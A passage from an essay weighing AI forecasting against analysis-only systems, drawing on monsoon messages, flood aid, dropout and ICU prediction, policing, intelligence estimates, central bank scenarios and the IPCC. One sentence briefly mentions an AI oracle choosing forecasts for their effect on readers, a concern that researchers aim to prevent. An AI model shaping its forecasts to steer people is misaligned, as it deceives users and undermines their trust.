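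There is less evidence about what farmers did with the messages. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted planting decisions such as when to sow and which crops to grow. Farmers change their plans every year as the weather develops, so a comparison with farmers who received no messages would be more informative. Vota (2026), in *India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions*, reports an estimate by the economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the project, that farmers gain more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Nobody measured that gain in farmers' harvests. The estimate could be right, because a text message costs very little, but the Telangana trial cannot confirm it. A few hundred households planting more cotton will not change the price, but it may fall if millions do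 the same, as in the old example of the wheat glut.

The ministry sent probabilities and left the decision to the farmers, because it didn't know their circumstances. A 30% chance of a dry spell after the first rains may be too risky for a family that lives off its crops, but acceptable to one with a secure income from other work.

India has since expanded the idea. In May 2026 its weather office launched its own AI forecasts for 3,196 local areas, with a stated error of four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*. A few weeks later the monsoon reached Kerala, in the far south, about five days outside the margin of the official forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). That miss is not evidence against the local forecasts, because the official forecast was a separate one for Kerala alone, and the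 monsoon's start there has little connection with its start elsewhere. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million in September to help bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years. Better evidence may come from Telangana, where a research group will evaluate a new service, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

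### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies usually pay after a disaster. Under forecast-based aid, donors agree beforehand what forecast will trigger payment. In July 2020, a forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh triggered such funding, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households around the time the water was rising.

Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues (2021) later compared these households with similar ones that had missed the payment. Those that received the cash were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The households were not chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The study also compared receiving $53 with receiving nothing, and that sum would help a poor family in most weeks of the year, so the result doesn't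 isolate the effect of the forecast. To measure that, researchers have to compare the same payment made before and after a flood.

Early payment also means donors will sometimes pay for floods that never come. Suppose a dollar paid before a flood does as much good as $1.50 paid afterwards, because families can move their animals and avoid expensive loans. Suppose also that a dollar paid before a flood that doesn't happen does as much good as 50 cents paid after a real one. If the chance of a flood is p, the early dollar is worth 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + p, so it beats waiting if p is above 50%. A donor who thinks early cash is worth more than this should accept a lower threshold and more false alarms.

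In Bangladesh, analysis might have worked almost as well as prediction for a warning of a few days, because a report of the river's height upstream would have described water already on its way. Preparations that take longer need a forecast of the rain.

Automatic payments can also fail because a model is wrong about the present. Malawi had bought drought insurance that paid out according to a computer model of the harvest. After the drought of 2016, the insurance at first paid nothing because the model was based on a slower-maturing type of maize than farmers had planted.

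### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

If schools give effective help, their warnings that a pupil will drop out should often turn out wrong. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a system that gave schools such warnings. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, attendance and family income, to estimate the chance that the pupil would finish high school on time. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk.

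In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The system therefore ranked pupils well, but its probabilities were much too low, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for non-White pupils. A school that first helped the pupils with the lowest predicted chances would have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils at equal risk.

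About two-thirds of school districts logged in to see the scores at least once a year, but what they did next is much less clear. The state advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how to help them or systematically record what schools tried.

To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just below and just above a cutoff. For most pupils, a score just below about 75.5% meant a high-risk label and a score just above it meant a moderate one. Pupils with scores of 75.4% and 75.6% are practically the same, so any clear gap in graduation between such pupils is probably due to the label. Comparing all high-risk pupils with the rest would not isolate the label's effect, because the rest were more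 likely to graduate anyway.

Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. An effect of 5 points would be valuable, as it is about the gap between a school that does worse than most in the state and one that does better than most. But the method measures only the effect on pupils near the cutoff, not on those with the very lowest scores. Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere found little benefit. In the larger one, which covered 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

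Former pupils suspected that the labels did harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes one who said the state was not giving such children a chance because it was "already labeling them". The results at the cutoff suggest that the high-risk label is unlikely to have lowered graduation rates by more than 2 points, but they don't measure whether teachers expected less of pupils labelled high-risk or how those pupils felt.

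Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed a separate score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. They looked at the 11% of pupils whom each model considered most at risk, about the share that the state labelled high risk. Of the pupils chosen using all the facts, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen using only school and district facts.

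The first model is more accurate, but the difference may not matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If extra help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 360 more pupils graduate whichever group receives it. This assumes the help works equally well for both groups. If it worked much better for pupils with a 50% chance of graduating than for those with a 75% chance, individual scores would be more useful. Help for whole districts would also miss struggling pupils in good schools.

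Wisconsin is nevertheless the strongest example here for the analysis-only position. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. An official can find those schools in a table of last year's graduation rates, without any forecast. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level information was also easier to act on, since a state can pay for smaller classes or better buildings in a whole school. The state lacked reliable ways to help students more than it lacked knowledge of who needed help. School-level facts are this informative because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

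### A poor prognosis in intensive care

In intensive care, acting on a prediction can remove the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, describes an imaginary coma patient called Chris. Tests of Chris's brain activity suggest a poor outcome, so the doctors withdraw life support, and Chris dies. If Chris would have recovered with more time, the prediction caused the death; otherwise it changed only how Chris died. Nobody can tell afterwards which happened, and the hospital records the prediction as correct either way.

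A model trained on such records can repeat the mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that reserves a machine that does the work of the lungs for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine, and dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and it gives similar patients a 0% chance. By then, better machines might have saved some of these patients, but the records wouldn't show it because such patients hadn't been given the machine.

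Successful treatment can make a useful model look inaccurate, as van Amsterdam and colleagues' theoretical result implies. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, doctors may arrange extra care that prevents the return (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025, *When Predictions Shape Reality*).

These examples are hypothetical, but doctors do withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied North American patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from some of them within three days because they expected severe brain damage. Based on similar patients whose treatment continued, the researchers estimated that about 26% of those withdrawn early would otherwise have survived, and 16% would have survived with reasonably good function. These figures are too high if the doctors saw signs of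 damage that the records did not capture, as they may have. The study also concerns doctors' predictions, not an AI's. Balcarcel and colleagues say there is little evidence that AI models improve patients' outcomes and, like van Amsterdam and colleagues, recommend randomised trials.

An analysis-only system would not solve this problem. Doctors have to decide whether to continue treatment, so they will draw a prognosis from whatever facts they have. Mertens adds that people may rely more on a diagnosis than on a prognosis because doctors state diagnoses with more confidence, although a diagnosis can be wrong too. Some brain monitors already display a patient's expected outcome as good, poor or uncertain, and relatives may see the screen before a neurologist has spoken to them. A display that labelled the same readings "severe damage" would contain no forecast but could easily affect relatives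 in the same way.

Forecasting survival both with and without the lung machine would address the problem more directly, but this requires data on similar patients who received it. A hospital that never gives it to people with a poor prognosis will have no such data.

In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could make these self-fulfilling predictions worse, but still see a use for it. Doctors and families already disagree about when treatment is pointless, and often judge it by unclear standards. Prince and colleagues think AI might help both sides agree on the facts, or estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted, which relatives get wrong in a third to a half of cases.

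### Patrols that shape the crime data

Police forces have used software to predict where crimes will happen, so they can send patrols there. Much of the data comes from the police, who find more of some crimes where they look harder. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, of which police discover 10 with ordinary patrols and 30 with extra patrols. If a program sends the extra patrols to whichever district recorded more offences the month before, the first district to get them will keep them. After a year the records show 360 offences in that district and 120 in the other, though each had 1,200. Burglary data are less vulnerable to this problem, because victims report burglaries wherever the police are.

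Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) showed how this could happen in a real city. They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program, on records of drug arrests in Oakland, California. Following its predictions would have sent police mostly to poorer neighbourhoods with large non-White populations, although surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The study was a simulation, so it shows a danger but did not measure the effects of real deployments. PredPol said that it did not use drug arrests in its own predictions.

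Field trials have had mixed results. In Los Angeles, George Mohler and colleagues (2015) chose at random each day whether officers would patrol places picked by an algorithm or by crime analysts. The algorithm's places had more crime than the analysts'. Patrols based on the algorithm were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4%, while those based on the analysts' picks had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, a predictive policing company. A later study of the trial found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND researchers compared a different predictive program with ordinary maps of recent crime and found no significant reduction in property crime.

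Both trials compared prediction with police work based on records of past crimes, which is close to analysis. Prediction did better in one trial and showed no clear advantage in the other. Police may be able to get most of the benefit of patrolling likely places from a good map of past crimes.

Predictions about individuals, which EU law now restricts, have a worse record. Chicago's police used a model to list the people with the highest predicted risk of being involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders and colleagues (2016) found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had received little guidance on how to use the list, and some seem to have used it to look for suspects.

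### Accurate warnings that people ignored

Officials in Wisconsin and Chicago had predictions but no clear plan for using them, a weakness that can do far more harm in a famine. From late 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, and UN food analysts repeatedly warned of a crisis in Somalia. In March 2011 they added that famine was possible if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, but aid increased sharply only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July. A later study estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people, many of them before the declaration.

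Disbelief in the forecast was not the only reason donors held back. The armed group al-Shabaab had expelled aid agencies from much of the south, and American agencies feared prosecution under anti-terrorism laws if their supplies reached the group. But the timing still counts against relying on analysis alone. The July declaration was analysis, a statement that people were already starving in large numbers. It moved donors more than the forecasts had, but it came too late for many of the victims.

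In 2022 the response to a similar forecast was better. Monitors projected that famine would begin in two Somali districts by the end of the year. Aid increased and no famine was declared, though a later study estimated that the drought killed about 43,000 people that year. The forecast would have scored badly if it had been judged by whether famine was declared.

Before the genocide in Rwanda, officials ignored facts about the present as well as a prediction. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the UN peacekeeping commander there, reported to headquarters in New York that an informant had described hidden weapons. The informant also had orders to register the Tutsi in the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but headquarters refused permission, partly because peacekeepers had died in a similar operation in Somalia the year before.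 The killing began in April. More analysis would probably not have changed the decision, because headquarters already knew about the weapons and the registration.

These cases don't show how often officials ignore good warnings. People remember Dallaire's message because the genocide happened, and they mostly forget warnings of massacres that never came. Since most alarms about rare crises are false, discounting one can be reasonable. The Bangladesh scheme reduced the problem by settling beforehand which forecast would release the money. Donors had to decide in advance, with time to think, how many false alarms they would tolerate, and the payments could then go out without further debate as the river rose.

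## Institutions that had to choose between forecasts and analysis

Long before AI systems could forecast, intelligence agencies, central banks and climate scientists had to decide how much to tell people about the future. American intelligence agencies express probabilities in standard phrases. The Bank of England has moved from one central forecast to several conditional ones and back. The IPCC projects how much the world will warm under given emissions scenarios, but does not say how likely those scenarios are.

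### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. The official had assumed much lower odds and was startled when Kent said about 65%. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

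Kent worried more about the disagreement among the writers than about the misunderstanding with the reader. The writers had agreed on a sentence and wrongly believed that they agreed on a forecast. No attack came, but the writers had meant such different things by the sentence that nobody could say whether the estimate was good.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave "probable", for example, a value of about 75%, give or take 12 points. Kent called the many colleagues who resisted "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. They thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. A survey in the same journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supported their point about readers. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about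 other phrases.

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began using percentages in some of its reports to show how likely its judgments were. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts that the agency asked 750 readers for their opinion. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, though they may have been keener than those who didn't reply. The agency then extended the practice to all the major judgments in one series of reports, but it faded within a few years. Marchio thinks this was mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Some analysts had also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One former analyst blamed poor training and the failure to track how accurate the judgments were. Without that record, nobody could show whether events the agency rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

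Two later failures revived the idea. According to National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand that agencies express uncertainty properly. The resulting directive, ICD 203, first appeared in 2007. A later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out seven bands of probability and the phrases analysts must use for them. The IPCC has its own scale, which gives the same words different meanings.

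| Phrase | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely, or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". Language models are trained on text by both groups, so a user who sees "likely" in a model's answer cannot tell which scale it is using, if any.

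Even a fixed phrase can be too coarse for a decision. Under ICD 203, a 12% chance that the troubled bank fails is "very unlikely", which covers 5% to 20%. The company that should break its loan agreement if the chance is above 8% could not tell from that phrase whether to do so. The phrase also sounds too reassuring for a 12% chance of losing $500,000. *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (National Academies, 2018) reports the psychologist Barbara Mellers's view that numbers are the easiest way to communicate uncertainty clearly, and that US government forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 support using them.

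It is unclear how closely analysts follow the directive. A commentator in The Cipher Brief claims that they seldom use its scale, because it is cumbersome and much of the best work happens in quick emails and phone calls. That is one person's impression, but it fits the earlier history, when the vocabulary fell out of use whenever its champions moved on.

ICD 203 tells analysts to give every judgment that would be useful and not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Kent had described why it is hard for analysts to refuse. When they said that something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to get the figure from people who knew less.

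### Reducing uncertainty without foretelling

Thomas Fingar, a former head of analysis for the American intelligence agencies, wrote in *Reducing Uncertainty* (2009) that prediction "is not—and should not be—the goal" of strategic analysis. He argued that analysts should identify the forces at work, what drives them and where they seem to be heading, so that officials can change the outcome. In his view, telling officials what will happen treats the future as if it were already settled.

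This is an argument against prophecy more than against probabilities. In the same lecture, Fingar said that analysis should help officials to "assess probabilities", and a judgment about where a trend is heading is a loose forecast. In *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Fingar (2011) also listed warning among the purposes of analysis and wanted it early enough for officials to act. Analysts cannot warn about everything that could happen, so they need at least a rough idea of what is likely. Designers of an analysis-only system can cite Fingar's reluctance to say that something will happen, but Fingar gives them little support for refusing to estimate its probability.

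*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) argues that analysts often cannot reduce uncertainty and should try to assess it instead. If analysts put the chance that a government will fall at 10%, then raise it to 40% after learning that its generals have quarrelled, they know more but are less certain of the outcome. An agency that measured its success by how much uncertainty it removed would have a reason to play down the quarrel.

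Analysis of the past and present can also be controversial. The most disputed finding in a 2007 estimate by American intelligence agencies was their judgment that Iran had stopped trying to design a nuclear weapon in 2003. CISAC's *Using intelligence to shape the future* notes that critics on both the right and the left attacked the estimate.

Fingar's agencies were stricter about recommendations. Law and professional ethics bar them from advocating policies, so the long-range study *Global Trends 2025* described trends and left officials to decide what to do. But Fingar and a colleague did tell Barack Obama, then president-elect, what they would do about some of the trends when he asked during a briefing on the study.

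### The Bank of England drops its central forecast, then brings it back

A central bank needs forecasts as well as analysis, because a change in interest rates takes many months to affect prices. By the time inflation is visible in the data, it is too late to prevent it. The bank must also partly guess the current state of the economy, since figures arrive late and statisticians later revise them.

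The Bank of England has long published a central forecast of the most likely path for inflation and growth over three years. It also drew "fan charts", with widening bands that showed how far wrong the forecast might be. After it failed to foresee the surge in inflation of 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened about as much, and that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable" given the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks.

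Bernanke's review recommended that the Bank of England improve its software and models, put less emphasis on its central forecast, and regularly publish scenarios beside it. It also recommended replacing the fan charts, which had weak foundations and which the public ignored, with the Bank's record of past errors. It did not advise the Bank to stop forecasting. The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations (Bank of England, 2024).

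The Bank's scenarios give figures for inflation, so they are conditional forecasts. The February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* presented scenarios alongside a central forecast in which inflation returned to the 2% target in April. Then the war with Iran raised energy prices, and inflation that month was 2.8%. The April 2026 report contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that in the mildest scenario, inflation peaked a little above 3.5% at the end of the year. In the harshest, energy prices rose to about the level that energy options traders thought they had a one-in-twenty chance of reaching.

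In June, Alan Taylor, one of the nine people who set British interest rates, argued that publishing scenarios without a central forecast could not be a lasting solution. Staff cannot build a scenario without a central case to depart from, according to *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), so the central forecast exists even when the Bank leaves it out. Each of the Bank's three scenarios combined an assumption about energy prices with one about how far wages and other prices would follow. There were three levels of each, which left six combinations unpublished. Taylor published the one that used the Bank's usual assumptions, and its path for inflation lay between those of the two milder scenarios.

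A member of the committee that had left out the forecast gave it to the public eight weeks later. Designers who let an AI system forecast privately but publish only analysis should expect something similar. If people want the forecast, someone may well release it, perhaps with less care than the institution would have taken.

Traders already had their own odds of a rate rise. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described how they reacted to the April meeting by cutting the chance of a rise in June from 70% to about 60%. This modest change reflected the vote on interest rates and the warnings about growth as well as the scenarios, so it does not show the effect of leaving out the forecast. The Bank's July report referred to a central projection again.

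The older forecasts had a problem that follows from the mathematics of performative forecasts. The Bank normally assumes that interest rates will follow the path that investors expect. If it then forecasts inflation of 1.6% in three years, which is below target, investors conclude that the committee will cut rates further than they had expected, and the forecast now rests on a path that nobody expects. Taylor calls this a "convoluted fixed-point problem". The committee sometimes responded by making quite large adjustments to the forecast to send investors the right signal about interest rates. Bernanke warned that such adjustments can mislead investors about the committee's real view. The forecasters had begun to choose figures partly for their effect on readers, which AI safety researchers want to prevent an oracle from doing.

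### Projections without odds on emissions

The IPCC has a better reason than most forecasters for not giving one forecast, which would have to predict what the governments that read its reports will do about emissions. It gives a projection for each of several paths instead. Its 2021 report estimated warming by the end of this century, compared with the late nineteenth century, as follows:

| Emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
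| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| High | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

The ranges express probabilities about the climate, because "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. The IPCC gives no probabilities for the rows.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to the lack of probabilities for the IPCC's emissions scenarios. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts won't estimate the odds of each path, users who know less will make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on political and social choices. Physicists can use repeated measurements to estimate how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide, but nobody can measure how often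 humanity chooses a given path. They thought that assigning probabilities would therefore present opinion as science.

Both sides were partly right. Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is convincing for a government deciding on its emissions, which needs to know what each choice would cause. It is much weaker for an engineer designing a sea wall, who has no control over the world's emissions and has to choose a height. If the engineer averages the five best estimates, the result is about 2.8°C of warming. Leaving out the highest path lowers it to about 2.4°C. The average treats every path as equally likely, so the number of paths the IPCC chose to print unintentionally determines the probability given to each.

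Schneider's prediction about users also largely came true. For years many researchers and journalists described a path with very high emissions as "business as usual", which made an extreme case sound like the expected one. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Nature* in 2020 and argued that scenarios should come with at least a rough indication of likelihood. The IPCC moved a little in that direction in its 2021 report. It noted that researchers now consider such high emissions unlikely because of changes in the energy sector, but said it had not assessed the likelihood of individual paths.

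### Whether scenarios are harmless

Some readers take scenarios for predictions, even though a designer might let an analysis-only system describe scenarios because they commit nobody to a prediction. *Global Trends 2020*, an earlier study in the American series, included a scenario in which jihadists establish a new caliphate. Fingar was surprised that many people new to the series took its scenarios for what the United States expected, or even wanted. He did not count these readers, so his lecture does not show how common the mistake is.

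The number of scenarios can also mislead readers. Taylor cites the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that people tend to assume the middle of three scenarios is the most likely. Labels may not prevent this, because people share striking passages without them. Kent's office once had to produce speculative tables about another country's future nuclear weapons, and staff printed a caution across them in red in case they became separated from the warnings in the text.

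In February 2026, share prices reportedly fell after Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario of an economic crisis caused by AI. Citrini had stated that the scenario was not a prediction.

A scenario could plausibly have this effect even on readers who believed the label. Suppose a crisis would halve the value of shares, and a vivid account of how it might happen leads investors to raise its probability from 2% to 4%. The expected loss rises from 1% to 2%, which is enough to lower share prices by about 1% even if nobody thinks the crisis is likely. Some traders may also sell only because they expect others to.

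The evidence that the Citrini scenario did move the market is weaker. The timing makes it a possible cause, but share prices fall on many days, and a fall after publication may be due to other news about AI, interest rates or company profits. Journalists also look for a cause after a fall, and would probably not have written about the same scenario if prices had risen. Better evidence would come from comparing companies named in the scenario with similar ones that weren't, minute by minute after investors began to share it. If the named payment companies fell by 6% and their unnamed rivals by 5%, for example, most of the fall would have to come from something else, or from readers applying the scenario to the whole industry.

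Even proof that the scenario lowered prices would not show that it did harm. If investors had overlooked a real risk, the lower prices were more accurate. A quick recovery without any new information would suggest that the scare was needless. In either case, a probability might have calmed readers. A stated 3% chance is less alarming than a detailed account of a collapse with no odds attached, and people can check it against later forecasts.

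### Governments that buy AI forecasts

Governments have begun to use AI forecasts, but they disclose little about how they use them. Hürriyet Daily News, for example, gave no details of Mantic's work for the British government. A contract shows that officials were interested, but it doesn't show that a forecast changed or improved a decision. India's monsoon messages are an exception, because outsiders can see both the forecasts and what the government did with them.

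American intelligence agencies at least have a relevant rule, ICD 203, which covers every analytic product and makes no exception for machine-written text. An analyst who includes an AI system's 20% forecast in a report therefore has to describe the quality of its sources, explain the uncertainty and consider alternatives. If an official asks a chatbot directly, the answer may never become a "product" and could bypass all of these checks.

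### What carries over to an AI system that millions consult

Kent's remedy would be much easier to apply to an AI system than it was to the CIA. Kent could not tell a general that a phrase the general had written by hand was not allowed, but a company can make its system give a number with every "likely". The company can also keep and score every forecast, which the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to do. The practice would be built into the system, so it need not end when its champion leaves, though a new manager could still switch it off.

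Dissent is harder for AI systems to reproduce. American intelligence estimates include competing judgments when agencies disagree, and members of the Bank of England's committee vote separately and explain their views. If millions of people consult one model, they are all exposed to the same blind spots. Models from different companies would be the nearest substitute for a second agency.

The Bank's and the IPCC's reasons for preferring conditional forecasts apply to few ordinary users. The Bank sets interest rates and governments can limit emissions, but someone choosing a mortgage controls neither energy prices nor interest rates. Suppose a fixed rate would cost a family £1,000 more than a variable one under a mild energy shock, save £200 under a moderate one, and save £5,000 under a severe one. If the chances are 50%, 45% and 5%, fixing loses an average of £160. If they are 40%, 40% and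 20%, it gains £680. An AI system that copied the Bank's April report would give the family three scenarios without probabilities, leaving them unable to choose.

The institutions also know who reads their work. Kent's reader could call to ask what a phrase meant, and Fingar's analysts knew what their officials were working on. A chatbot can ask its users what is at stake for them, but it usually can't check their answers, and it can't tell whether a question about a weak bank comes from a depositor, a journalist or someone betting on the bank's collapse.

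The greatest difference is in how the forecasts reach people. An intelligence estimate goes to a few officials in secret. The Bank publishes its report to everyone at the same moment, and journalists and rival economists can criticise it within the hour. An AI system's answers are private, like an intelligence estimate, but can reach as many people as the Bank's report. If 100,000 depositors ask the same system about their bank in one evening, the private answers may together have the effect of a public announcement. The central bank would not know what the depositors had read. Only the company that runs the system could see that they were all asking, and no institution described here has had to decide what to do with that knowledge.

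## Who answers for a forecast

When a company rejects a job applicant because software predicted poor performance, the manager can blame the software, and its maker can say that the manager decided. Critics of AI prediction argue that institutions use forecasts to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. Supporters argue that forecasters are easier to hold to account than analysts, because anyone can score a probability with a date attached, while nobody can show that a vague analysis was wrong. The critics' case is strongest for predictions about individual people, and the supporters' for forecasts of public events that few people act on.

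### The applicant whom every employer rejects

Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) argues that predictions are often "power plays in disguise". In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz gives the example of an astrologer whom King Louis XI planned to have thrown out of a window. The king first asked how long the astrologer would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him.

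The book's modern example is a job applicant whom software judges unemployable. Véliz describes the case in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation about the book. Other employers use the same software, or software trained on much the same data, so they reject the applicant too. The applicant stays out of work, and the software's users can then call it 99.9% accurate.

Sharing hiring software harms applicants even if each employer uses it carefully. Suppose an applicant with an unusual career has a 20% chance of an offer from each of ten employers. If the employers judge independently, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If all ten rely on the same program and so make the same decision, it is 20%. No manager decided to shut the applicant out of the whole market, so the applicant has nobody to complain to.

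The example also shows how track records can mislead. Suppose the software gives 1,000 such applicants a 1% chance of finding work within a year, but half of them would find it if employers ignored the forecast. If employers did ignore it, its Brier score would be about 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If every employer instead rejects them because of the forecast, none finds work, and the score is an almost perfect 0.0001. An auditor who saw only that score would rate the software highly. Employers could expose the error by hiring a few rejected applicants at random and checking how well they did.

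Véliz concludes that nobody should use predictions about individuals to decide who gets a job or a grant, and especially not in criminal justice. She accepts forecasts about populations, for example in public health or supply chains, if their users keep the limits of prediction in mind. That would allow most forecasts of crises.

Some of Véliz's broader claims are weaker. One is that statements about the future are never factual. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book, replies that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. The dispute matters little for forecasts that only give probabilities. Véliz also argues that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because the predictors are determining what people do. That is true of the job applicant, but the superforecasters who did well on the Senate races of November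 2026 did not decide how Americans voted.

### Seven objections to predicting people's lives

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about them. Wang and colleagues found 47 likely examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The researchers raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases.

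| Objection | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Courts set higher bail for people with a high predicted risk of reoffending, which can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The data measure the wrong thing | A health company used the cost of patients' care to represent how much care they needed |
| New cases differ from the training data | In some places that use one American risk score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it |
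| People's lives are hard to predict | A formula with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot contest the result | Dutch authorities who used an algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

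Wang and colleagues also dispute the umbrella example from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a decision requires only a prediction, not knowledge of causes. They say they have found no real policy problem like this. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until the institution that wants to use one has justified it, and they provide 27 questions for the institution to answer.

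This demand is reasonable when a court decides whether to jail someone, because the person cannot go to another court. It would be excessive for a travel company choosing whom to show an advertisement, as Wang and colleagues accept. Their argument does not cover forecasts of wars or bank failures, because they limit it to predictions about individuals.

Many of the seven objections also apply to human judgment. A recruiter may mistake confidence for ability or refuse to explain a rejection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human decisions are noisy and biased, and that a formal system can make discrimination easier to see. Journalists could compare COMPAS's scores with later arrests because the courts had the scores in writing. They could not have done this with judges' unrecorded impressions.

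### What a score leaves undecided

The journalists who examined COMPAS found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Supporters of COMPAS replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose a system gives everyone in two groups of 100 people either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and is perfectly calibrated for each group.

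| | Given 60% | Given 20% | Number who reoffend | Given 60% among those who don't reoffend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 28 | 8 of 72 (11%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are three times as likely to get the high score as those in Group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated system generally can't remove this gap unless its predictions are perfect. People can see the problem in the record, but they still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

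Even that argument is impossible with vague analysis, which nobody can score. But courts usually consider one disaster at a time, and one outcome is a poor test of a forecast. Italian judges faced this problem after an earthquake in 2009.

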